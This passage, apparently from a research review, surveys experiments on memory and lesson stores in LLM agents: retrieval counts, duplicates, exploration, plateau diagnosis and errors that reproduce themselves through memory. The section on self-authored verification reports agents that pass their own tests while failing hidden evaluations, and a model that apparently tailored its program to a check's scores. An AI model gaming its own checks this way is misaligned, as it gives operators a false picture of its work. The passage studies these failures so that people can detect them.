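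Averaged over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash's score on AppWorld rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with all 164 of its guidelines. That gain is just over two standard errors if CUGA is about as noisy as the research agent. With only the 29 best-supported guidelines, the model scored 88.4%. These results are better evidence that less common lessons matter than DeepSeek's are. For watsonx Orchestrate, the only published evidence is the pair of expense claims.

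### ReasoningBank and its own verdicts

Ouyang and colleagues found that their agent did best when it saw very little of its store. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's shopping tasks, they varied the number of past experiences in the prompt, each of which brings up to three lessons:

| Past experiences in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
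| 4 | 44.4% |

Going from one experience to four lowered the score by ten tasks out of 187. The score fell with every addition, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The best number of experiences differs between studies, however. *EnvPilot* (2026), an agent that sets up software environments, succeeded on 68.75% of tasks with five retrieved experiences, 75.00% with ten and 71.43% with 20. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), web agents improved with up to five experiences and then levelled off. An "experience" can be anything from one sentence to a long record, so the number that works in one system is a poor guide to what will work in another.

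With one experience in the prompt, ReasoningBank raised overall success on WebArena by 4.6 to 8.3 points, depending on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, the agents chose more individual steps correctly but still completed at most 5.1% of tasks without an error. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may gain less. When Yan and colleagues tested other learning methods, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.9% without memory and between 61.9% and 67.0% with ACE or A-Mem.

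ReasoningBank's gain comes partly from learning from failures. On the shopping tasks, the agent scored 46.5% when it stored lessons from successes only and 49.7% when it also stored lessons from failures. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on BFCL. Their agent averaged 40.3% without memory, 40.8% when it kept adding lessons from every new attempt, and 44.3% when it added lessons from successes only. The researchers suggest that a single failed attempt often doesn't contain enough information to explain the failure, so the agent stores a wrong diagnosis.

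ReasoningBank's agent learned from its own verdicts on whether it had completed each task, and about a quarter of those verdicts were wrong on the shopping tasks. Simulated judges with the same error rate did little harm to performance, but the simulation flipped verdicts at random. A real judge probably repeats the same mistake on the same kind of task, and the resulting lessons would reinforce one another.

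Agents with a reliable check avoid this problem. *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Sarukkai and Zhang) describes a loop in which a verifier checks every attempt and only verified solutions enter the store. Results from such a loop may not carry over to an agent that has to judge its own attempts.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried getting more experience from each task rather than adding tasks. The agent attempted each one five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons. With Flash, this raised the WebArena score from 48.8% to 51.8%, a modest gain for five times as many attempts.

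### Duplicates

As a store grows, a growing share of what the agent writes to it is already there. Suppose that every task depends on one of 100 equally common lessons. After n tasks, the agent has encountered, on average, a fraction 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the lessons, which is 63% after 100 tasks, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. The second hundred tasks add about 23 lessons, and the third hundred add only eight or nine.

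Real lessons aren't equally common, but support counts give a rough idea of how many remain. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next lesson is new is the number of lessons seen only once divided by the total number of lessons. For DeepSeek on AppWorld, that is 144/290, or about 50%. Cautious merging inflates this figure, because two wordings of the same advice may count as two lessons. A new lesson also isn't necessarily useful. Still, DeepSeek seems to have had more to learn from AppWorld after 147 trajectories.

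Duplicates can also crowd out other lessons when the number of retrieved items is fixed. In IBM's raw data, five tasks had each produced a lesson about pagination, and these could fill all the places in the prompt. Merging similar entries helps. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents*, reduced 2,883 trajectories to 1,858 entries by combining those that shared a strategy.

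### Distraction

Long records use up the model's attention as well as tokens. Shen and colleagues found that adding more raw trajectories to the prompt could eventually lower performance, while performance held up better with short lessons.

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, measured how much of a past experience an agent uses. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 try to fix 99 software bugs with access to a record of a related fix, and counted what share of the file and function names in that record appeared in the agent's work. The agent used 27% of the names when the record was a raw trajectory of more than 100,000 tokens, 46% when it was a prose summary, and 69% when it was a 270-token document that described how to locate, understand, fix and verify the bug.

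Even the right trajectory hardly helped in raw form. The agent fixed 24 bugs with it and 23 without, while cost-weighted token use rose from 452,000 to 768,000 per task. REM shows the agent the short document first and adds the earlier edits only if the agent runs into trouble. With REM, the agent fixed an average of 27.6% of bugs over three runs, compared with 24.9% without memory. That difference isn't statistically significant, but REM cut costs by 17%.

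In the blog post *Agentics*, the practitioner theahura (2026) reports a similar experience with raw records. Coding agents that could search the transcripts of their earlier sessions did no better than agents that couldn't, and possibly slightly worse. theahura's explanation is that the agents already wrote down whatever mattered in documentation and commit messages, so the transcripts mostly added what they had chosen to leave out.

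This is weak evidence, because the post gives no success rates and doesn't describe the tasks or how the comparison worked, and its author sells agent tools. The company had earlier built a product on the belief that transcripts were valuable, so the result was unwelcome, which makes it somewhat more credible. But the agents had unusually good documentation, and the result concerns searchable transcripts, not lessons extracted from them. The post also reports that staff accept fewer than 20% of the changes the company's agents propose to their own skills, and concludes that the rest would have made the agents worse, though a rejected change may simply have been unnecessary.

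### Tasks beyond the model's ability

A lesson can tell an agent which page limit to set, but it can't supply the ability to plan and carry out a long task. Returns should therefore be small both for a model that can't use the advice and for one that doesn't need it. Cao and colleagues' results fit this well. They built a fixed store for each of three Qwen3 models and tested it on two benchmarks:

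| Model | AppWorld without memory | Gain | BFCL without memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | +2.1 | 40.3% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.6% | +2.8 | 48.7% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.2% | +4.3 | 54.6% | +1.5 |

The largest of the three models gained most on AppWorld, which was hard for all of them, while the smallest gained most on BFCL, which was easier. Some of these differences are small, and the 14B model gained most on BFCL when the agents kept updating their stores during the test. But the same three models showed opposite trends on the two benchmarks, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model gains.

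The quality of the lessons also depends on the ability of the model that writes them. Qwen3-8B scored 47.8% on BFCL with lessons written by Qwen3-32B, and 44.5% with lessons it wrote itself. In IBM's study every model wrote its own lessons, so a weak model had worse lessons and more difficulty using them.

Stored experience can also make strong models perform worse. Chen and colleagues gave five models the same stored bug fixes. The three that fixed at most 31.3% of bugs unaided gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from the short document, while the two that fixed more than 47% did worse with every form of memory. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The pattern was the same when the models were given the correct past fix, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document distracts a model that would have found the bug by itself.

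Chen and colleagues ran each model only once on 99 tasks, and Opus 4.8's loss is eight tasks. If the pattern is real, it seems to contradict IBM's finding that stronger models can use more memory, but the two stores held different information. IBM's guidelines describe how AppWorld's applications behave, which even a strong model has to discover. Chen and colleagues' documents describe how to fix other bugs, and they are based on trajectories that came with the benchmark rather than from the agents' own work.

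No published result predicts how much of the experience store an agent should be given for a new combination of model, store and task. An operator can find out by setting aside some tasks before extracting any lessons, then comparing three settings on them: no memory, a small selection and the whole store. The operator needs to repeat the comparison when the model changes, because a stronger model may no longer need advice that helped the previous one.

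## Finding out why an agent has stopped improving

When an agent's learning curve flattens, there may be little left to learn, or the agent may be failing to store, find or use what it needs, and the curve looks the same either way. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) traces such failures in the recurring grid puzzles described earlier, a stream of 200 based on 25 hidden rules. The penalty is one point for each demonstration or wrong answer and 16 points for each puzzle the agent fails to solve.

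The three frameworks running GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing, each for a different reason. Hermes stored only general advice. In prime-agent, notes disappear after each session unless the agent marks them as global, which it never did in 600 sessions. openclaw stored almost nothing unprompted. When told to save notes, it wrote up to 84 in a run, but it opened a note about the puzzle it was working on in only 1 of 329 recorded returns.

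When told to save a program for each rule and to look for a saved one first, all three spent 62% to 72% less on a final test of familiar puzzles than they did with an empty store, so there had been plenty to learn.

### Causes and tests

A tester should first make sure that the plateau is real, using frozen-store tests and the noise floor. These are the most likely causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
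|---|---|---|
| The tasks are at their ceiling | Use harder tasks of the same kind | The gain over the memoryless run returns |
| The tasks share nothing | Put an expert-written lesson in the prompt | The score stays the same although the model follows the lesson |
| The agent has the right lesson but doesn't retrieve it | Insert the stored lesson by hand | The score rises |
| The agent never tries alternatives | Force it to try other methods | One of them beats its usual method |
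| The agent can't tell better from worse | Have an outside check grade the same attempts | The two sets of verdicts often disagree, and learning resumes with the outside ones |

Giving the agent an expert-written lesson narrows down the cause most. If the lesson helps, the tester should check whether the store already holds an equivalent one. If it does, the problem is probably retrieval. If it doesn't, the tester can check the trajectories to see whether the agent ever tried the better method. An agent that never tried it needs to explore more, while one that tried it and dropped it probably misjudged the result or was unlucky.

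A plateau can have several causes at once, so a failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. For example, nobody could see that openclaw didn't read its notes until it had written some.

### Tasks at their ceiling

GLM-5.3 Flash, running in prime-agent, solved 148 of the 154 returning puzzles for which it already had a stored note. Its success rate had almost no room to improve, but it still spent about 20% of the available budget on these puzzles. Testers should therefore look at cost and steps before looking for harder tasks.

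The ceiling can also be far below 100% if the agent's tools or permissions rule out the solution. Lu (2026) shows this in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, using a simple search procedure instead of a language model. The procedure repairs small programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through seven operators. When it can edit only the four operators next to the inputs, it can produce 81 of the 2,187 target programs. Feedback about where each attempt went wrong cut the average number of attempts from 41 to 5.6 but didn't let the procedure produce any more targets. It needed permission to edit the other three operators to produce the rest.

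To check for such a limit, a person can attempt a few of the failed tasks with exactly the agent's tools and permissions.

### Nothing to carry over

For the next test, someone who knows the work writes the best lesson they can, and the agent attempts new tasks with the lesson in its prompt. A higher score shows that the tasks have something in common. If the score stays the same, the tester still has to check whether the model used the lesson.

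Lenton and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether an agent could transfer knowledge to puzzles with unfamiliar rules. All the rules combine functions from one library, so the researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash the 131 functions behind the 25 rules in its stream. The functions didn't reduce its spending on new puzzles, but they didn't reduce it on the familiar puzzles either, even though those puzzles' rules are made of these functions. GLM used the functions in fewer than 10% of its attempts. Most of its spending on new puzzles also went on demonstrations, which a library of functions can't replace.

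There was in fact something general to learn. When Lenton and colleagues trained the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate GLM's play, its spending on new puzzles fell by 29%. Part of that drop came from learning to operate the framework, which the untrained model did badly. But the trained model also solved more new puzzles than the untrained model did without the framework.

A tester can avoid a misleading result by including a few tasks that the expert wrote the lesson for. If the lesson doesn't help even on those tasks, the model probably isn't using it, and the tester can't learn much about whether the other tasks have anything in common.

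### The lesson is there, but the model doesn't see it

GLM-5.3 Flash in prime-agent is the case mentioned earlier in which the agent had stored a rule for every puzzle but saw the right one on only 40 of 154 returns, because the framework lists just six notes before each puzzle. The missed notes were expensive:

| Returning puzzles | Demonstrations requested per puzzle | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|
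| Right note shown (40) | 0.88 | 10.6% |
| Right note not shown (114) | 2.11 | 23.7% |
| Empty store (separate run) | 2.29 | 24.7% |

When the note didn't appear, the agent spent nearly as much as it did with an empty store. If the 40 puzzles were typical, the agent lost about two-thirds of the store's potential savings because of missed notes. The puzzles may not have been typical, since GLM had written up to nine notes about some of them, which probably made those puzzles more likely to appear in the list. The agent could also search or read the store itself, but did so on only 43 of the 154 returns.

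Inserting lessons by hand removes this uncertainty, because the tester decides which tasks get them. Lenton and colleagues did something similar in bulk, giving Qwen3.5-9B the programs and notes that GLM had saved. When told where to find the files, Qwen spent 34% less on familiar puzzles than with an empty store. With all 71 files in its prompt, about 89,000 tokens, it spent 64% less. With a letter of advice that GLM wrote from the same files, at under 1,800 tokens, it spent only 25% less.

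Some of the loss comes after retrieval. Over the last 50 puzzles of the stream, Qwen opened a stored program on 30. The program would have given the right answer on 27 of them, but Qwen solved only 17. In two cases it ran a correct program on a grid it had copied wrongly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a model can ignore or misapply what it retrieves, even when retrieval is excellent. If an inserted lesson doesn't help, the tester should read the trajectory to see what the model did with it.

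### Giving up on the better method

An agent can also stop improving because it abandoned a good method after a bit of bad luck. This can happen even if every verdict it receives is correct.

Suppose an agent knows that method A succeeds 60% of the time. It tries a new method, B, which really succeeds 80% of the time, and drops B as soon as B's observed success rate falls below 60%. If the first trial fails, the observed rate is 0% and the agent goes back to A. This happens to 20% of agents. If the first trial succeeds and the second fails, the observed rate is 50%, so the agent also drops B. This happens to another 16% of agents (0.8 × 0.2), so after two trials 36% have dropped the better method.

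The remaining agents succeed on their first two trials, so a failure on the third still leaves their success rate at 67%. A second failure on the fourth lowers it to 50%. The probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 2.6%.

| Trials of method B | Agents that have dropped it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% |
| 4 | 38.6% |
| 10 | 41.5% |
| No limit | 42.8% |

Almost all the damage happens in the first two trials. The agents that drop B get no further evidence about it, so more tasks can't correct the mistake. A large group of such agents would level off at an average success rate of about 71%, although each could have reached 80%.

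The opposite mistake, overrating a method that happens to start well, corrects itself. If the method's true success rate is 50%, the agent keeps using it, the observed rate falls towards 50%, and the agent eventually drops it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on a cold one either. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. A learner that repeats what worked and avoids what failed will look cautious even if it has no dislike of risk. According to Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias also occurs when a learner tries an apparently worse option less often instead of dropping it, because underestimates still last longer.

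A better rule than "drop B below 60%" would make the mistake less often, but even the best possible rule may not eliminate it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how customers will respond to them. Economists call this a two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers. The shop values later profits less than immediate ones and follows the best plan for its total profit. It can still settle on the worse price for good, which is known as incomplete learning, because at some point another experiment costs more than the shop expects to gain from it.

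An agent with only 20 tasks left may be right to stick with a method that is probably second best. Giving up on another method after two trials is hard to justify if the agent will process thousands of expense claims.

### Whether language models do this

A language-model agent usually writes lessons instead of calculating success rates. A lesson such as "avoid tool B" can remain after any record of how little evidence supported it has been lost.

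*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this step with eleven models. In each of 256 invented situations, a log showed how two tools had performed over the last 180 to 365 runs. One had succeeded at least 80% of the time and the other at most 70%. The model then read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full log, then chose a tool for the next run.

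After so many runs, one more failure should hardly affect the choice of tool. But the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases with the lesson from the failed run in memory, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. The effect was much larger when the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent. That is partly reasonable, since without that statement a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken.

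In six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, bad luck clearly affected later choices through the lessons the models wrote. The effect stayed below 10 percentage points in the three Claude 5.5 models and the two GPT-6 models. A different instruction that allowed the model to say nothing needed to change, used after both successes and failures, lowered the average rate of wrong choices to 3.1%. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the model read a single lesson once per session, so the results don't show whether an agent would later return to the better tool. Real agents also rarely have a log of several hundred runs to check a lesson against.

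In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash explore a 25-room maze 20 times, either without memory or with Reflexion. The Reflexion agent found a route to a 40-point reward and kept repeating it. It never found the room worth 80 points, which the agent without memory occasionally reached. In three text adventure games, the Reflexion agent usually had a higher average score than the agent without memory but a lower maximum.

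A tester can compare an agent's best results with and without its memory store, which takes little effort and requires no forced trials. If the best of 20 attempts without the store is clearly better than the best of 20 with it, a better method exists and the learning agent isn't finding it. Both agents need the same number of attempts, because the best result tends to improve with more attempts.

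Other evidence suggests the same. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes how language models tend to settle too early on options known to give rewards in bandit problems, and reports that further training improved their scores largely by making this behaviour more sophisticated. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), people varied their strategies between episodes, while agents more often reused what had worked before.

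### Exploration and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of trials. If the agent in the earlier example tried method B ten times before judging it, the chance of an observed rate below 60% would be only 3.3%.

An agent can also retry rejected methods occasionally. If it uses B on a random 5% of its next 1,000 tasks, it gets about 50 more trials, enough to correct an unlucky start. If B is really worse and succeeds only 40% of the time, those trials lead to about ten extra failures.

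A more efficient approach explores more where the agent knows less. One of the rules that Li and colleagues tried, known as UCB, gives each option a score of

r̄ + c√(log N / n)

where r̄ is the option's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of trials across the options, and c sets how much to explore. Take c = 1, and suppose A has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials while B has failed its only trial. A scores 0.6 + 0.21 = 0.81 and B scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent gives B another chance. By default, Li and colleagues' system uses Thompson sampling instead, which draws a random plausible value for each option and picks the highest. An option with uncertain results will sometimes win the draw.

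These rules need a list of options, and a language-model agent doesn't start with one. Li and colleagues' system, APEX, therefore keeps a map of intermediate goals and regularly prompts the model to identify options it encountered but never pursued. In the game Deephome, APEX averaged 103.4 points over its last five attempts, compared with 29.6 for Reflexion and 17.2 for an agent without memory. On WebArena's Reddit tasks, APEX succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the agent without memory and 36.2% for Reflexion. On the map tasks, the agent without memory succeeded 56.3% of the time, and APEX improved on that by about one percentage point.

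But APEX could play each game 50 times and attempt each web task five times, and its failures had no lasting consequences. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a setting closer to real deployments, where the agent gets each task only once, its actions have lasting effects, and it may not be able to retry.

Even when failures are only inconvenient, they add up. Suppose an agent tests ten new methods for ten tasks each. One of them succeeds 80% of the time and the other nine succeed 40%, compared with 60% for the usual method. The tests lead to about 16 more failures than the usual method would have had on those 100 tasks. If the agent then adopts the best method, it needs another 80 tasks to make up for them. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the agent has a thousand tasks ahead of it when it starts, but not if it has 150.

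Some failures are too serious to risk for the sake of learning. An expense assistant, for example, shouldn't submit a real claim twice to find out whether it gets paid twice. The operator can let it experiment in a test account, on copies of old claims, or on drafts that a person must approve before they take effect. The agent can do most of its exploration on reversible tasks, provided they resemble the rest of its work.

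Giving an agent time to explore doesn't guarantee that it will explore usefully. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore an environment before they received a task, and found that poor exploration could lower their later success. The wording of feedback also affects how much models explore. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), models explored considerably more when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. Having the scaffold schedule trials is probably safer than relying on the model to experiment on its own.

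### When the agent can't tell better from worse

Exploration only helps if the agent recognises a better result when it finds one. An agent that judges its own work depends on being able to check an answer more reliably than it can produce one, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Such a gap is plausible for a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check, but less so for a sales forecast or a medical diagnosis, where checking the answer may take the same knowledge as finding it.

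*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes growing doubt that models are always better at judging answers than at producing them. Models are often no better at picking their best answer than at giving a good one in the first place. They also tend to prefer their own output, and can correct a mistake in a user's text while missing the same mistake in their own.

Where the gap exists, it can close as tasks get harder. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to get better at logic puzzles involving two or three people, but couldn't give itself good enough feedback to master puzzles involving six to eight. Larger models came closer to the results of training with correct answers, while the smallest model often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

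Experience doesn't necessarily improve a model's judgement of its own ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts, one after another. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure, and it could solve about half of the tasks. Every model kept overestimating its chances, even though it could see all its earlier results. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did learn to turn down more contracts and so earned more, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

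An agent that writes its own tests can get perfect scores on them while performing badly. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models improve a program that plays Atari games over ten rounds, editing both the program and its tests. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on their own tests for all five games. On hidden evaluations, its Breakout program scored 7.4 points, compared with 30.5 for a human player, and its Pong program lost every point. These agents rewrote code and had no experience store, but like agents that have one, they had to decide which changes to keep.

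Guo and colleagues also give a formula for how well an agent can make that decision using only evidence it produces itself. Let α be the probability that it rejects a harmless change and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

where P₊ and P₋ describe the evidence that the agent sees after harmless and harmful changes. TV measures how different they are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Suppose an agent's tests pass after 90% of harmless changes and 80% of harmful ones. TV is then 0.1, and the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. If the agent accepts whatever passes, it wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless changes and accepts 80% of the harmful ones. A stricter threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

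Asking the same judge several times may not help much. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five verdicts is right 84% of the time. But a model that misinterprets a task will probably do so on every call, and Lu points out that the mathematics of majority votes doesn't cover such correlated verdicts.

An outside signal can get past the limit because it adds evidence that the agent didn't produce. Guo and colleagues added a check that compared each new program with the current one on hidden games and rejected the new program if it was clearly worse. The agent saw only whether the check had accepted its program. GPT-5.5's Breakout score rose to 15.2, and all six models tested on this game did at least as well with the hidden check as under any other condition. When GPT-5.5 also saw the check's scores, it reached only 8.3, perhaps because it began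 to tailor its program to them. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each condition had only three runs and results varied widely between runs.

The signal has to concern what the agent gets wrong. If an assistant keeps choosing the wrong expense category, a message that the finance system accepted the claim doesn't help it. Correct category labels do help, as correct labels helped ACE in the FiNER experiment.

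To find out whether an agent has plateaued because it misjudges its own work, the tester can have a person or a reliable test suite grade about 50 attempts without seeing the agent's verdicts. If the agent is right about 75% of the time, a sample of 50 estimates its accuracy to within about 12 percentage points. The sample should include attempts with unfamiliar methods, because an agent may judge routine work well but misjudge new work. If the verdicts often disagree, the tester can run the stream again from the same store, once with the agent's own verdicts and once with outside ones. If only the run with outside verdicts improves, better feedback will help the agent more than additional tasks will.

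## When an agent learns its own mistakes

Some agents get worse as they learn. Competence drift is a fall in an agent's success rate caused by what it has stored in memory. Comparing the agent with a run without memory distinguishes this drift from a fall caused by harder tasks.

An expense assistant could drift in at least four ways. It could retrieve an old claim that it filed under the wrong category and repeat the mistake. It could write a wrong lesson, like the pagination rule on AppWorld, and apply it to every claim. It could record a failed claim as a success because the form went through without an error. Or it could keep following a spending limit that the company has since changed.

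### Copying flawed records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store past attempts without extracting lessons from them. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies types of attack in network traffic. All three ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, the scaffold retrieved one to four similar past tasks and the agent's answers to them.

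The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't show that agents copy errors, because similar questions tend to have similar correct answers. In a more convincing experiment, AgentDriver retrieved the same past tasks as before, but with the correct answers in place of its own. It did better immediately, and when it had been storing everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it worked through more tasks. Only the stored answers differed, so errors in them must have caused the worse performance.

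The researchers also compared rules for adding records. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

| What the agent added to its store | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

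Adding every attempt to the store was worse than adding nothing for two of the agents. The differences for the CIC-IoT agent are small compared with the standard error of about two points. None of these runs had an empty store, so we can't tell from them whether a polluted store is worse than no store.

The language model filtered EHRAgent's attempts poorly. It approved 1,781 of them, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly in the whole run, so at least 58% of the added records were wrong. Accuracy was still nearly twice what it was with the fixed store, presumably because a record with a wrong answer can contain useful steps, such as which table to query. A store can therefore help despite holding many errors, and an operator can't judge from the number of errors whether the agent is drifting.

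Deleting records helped only when task results were judged accurately. One rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. A second rule deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. When results were judged against correct answers, the second rule raised EHRAgent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the CIC-IoT agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. Using both rules shrank EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 248 without losing any of the improvement. When a language model judged the results, the second rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's errors sometimes led to useful records being deleted.

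Xiong and colleagues report that selective adding and deleting gave an average benefit of about 10 points over storing everything. With both deletion rules, the agents gained an average of 17 points when the verdicts were based on correct answers and 4.5 points when they came from a language model. Most operators will see a gain closer to the lower figure.

### Wrong lessons that come back

A lesson can spread an error further than a single record can. Suppose the expense assistant stores the lesson that taxi receipts belong under entertainment. It then files ten taxi claims that way, and its trajectories record all ten. If the operator deletes the lesson but leaves the trajectories, a model that looks for patterns in them may write the same lesson again.

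Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. They express the chance that one round of lesson-writing adds a bad lesson in this way as

q × α × η

where q is the chance that the model reads a trajectory produced with a bad lesson in the prompt, α is the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and η is the chance that the system stores it. If q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, the result is 18%. Reducing any of the three to zero breaks the cycle. Deleting the original lesson changes none of them directly, because the trajectories remain.

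Wang and colleagues measured the effect of stored lessons by running three models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online purchases) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers ran a frozen-store test of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld. The table gives the success rates after the tenth round, averaged over three runs. The last column shows their own method, Anti-Persistence, which writes lessons for one task and then discards them.

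| Model and benchmark | No memory | ExpeL | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Discarded lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 7.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 38.0% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
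| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 32.8% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.3% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

ExpeL's effect on ALFWorld depended heavily on the model. It raised Qwen's success rate by about 18 points and lowered Llama's by 22. Llama fails most of these tasks unaided, so it had fewer successes to learn from, but its weakness doesn't fully explain the drop. On WebShop, ExpeL helped Llama and hurt the much stronger Gemma. Llama also improved on ALFWorld when it used the researchers' plainer lesson memory, so the harm probably came from how ExpeL writes or presents its lessons.

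The paper's title is stronger than its results. Lessons alone scored higher than no memory in all nine settings, but lower than plain stored trajectories in seven of them. Adding lessons to the trajectories also lowered the score in seven settings.

Wrong lessons may not explain all of these losses. Llama averaged 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task with both kinds of memory, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone. Wang and colleagues note that this is consistent with an agent ending its attempts too early. A long or confusing prompt could have that effect even if every lesson in it were correct.

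### Discarding lessons after use

Anti-Persistence keeps trajectories and their outcomes. When a new task arrives, the scaffold retrieves up to five similar attempts and uses them in one of four ways. It can show them to the agent unchanged, or have a model extract action patterns or a broader strategy from the successes, or a list of mistakes to avoid from the failures. The scaffold deletes this guidance after the agent attempts the task, so η in the formula is zero.

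The scaffold chooses among the four with a rule similar to the UCB score described earlier, but it uses results from similar tasks, gives recent ones slightly more weight, and subtracts 0.05 for an extra model call. In a constructed example, the task is to heat an egg and put it on the table. The retrieved failures include an attempt to heat a tomato that the agent wasn't holding, so the guidance is to pick up the egg first.

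The method succeeded on an average of 59.9% of tasks across the nine settings, compared with 53.5% for trajectories alone and 40.6% for no memory. It lost by about one task in each of two settings, both with Gemma. Storing trajectories and lessons together scored 56.3% on ScienceWorld against the method's 54.1%, and Reflexion scored 98.0% on ALFWorld against its 97.3%. The extra guidance didn't raise the number of model calls, which averaged 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone.

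The advantage over plain trajectories depends on the scaffold's settings, so it is less certain than the averages suggest. Wang and colleagues varied how many trajectories the scaffold retrieved, how many past outcomes it consulted, and how quickly it discounted old ones. Their default did best in every case. For Qwen on WebShop, the alternatives scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for trajectories alone. On ALFWorld, the alternatives still beat trajectories alone. If the defaults were chosen even partly using results on these same tasks, the averages overstate what an operator should expect elsewhere.

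Discarding lessons also means that the model has to work out a correct lesson again each time, even one that took many attempts to learn, and the five trajectories it sees may not be the right ones.

### How good the evidence for the cycle is

The experiment closest to a direct comparison changed only whether the scaffold deleted the guidance the model wrote for each task or stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points on the same benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show why storing the guidance did harm. One possible reason is that guidance written for one task, such as heating an egg, can be bad advice for another, such as washing a plate.

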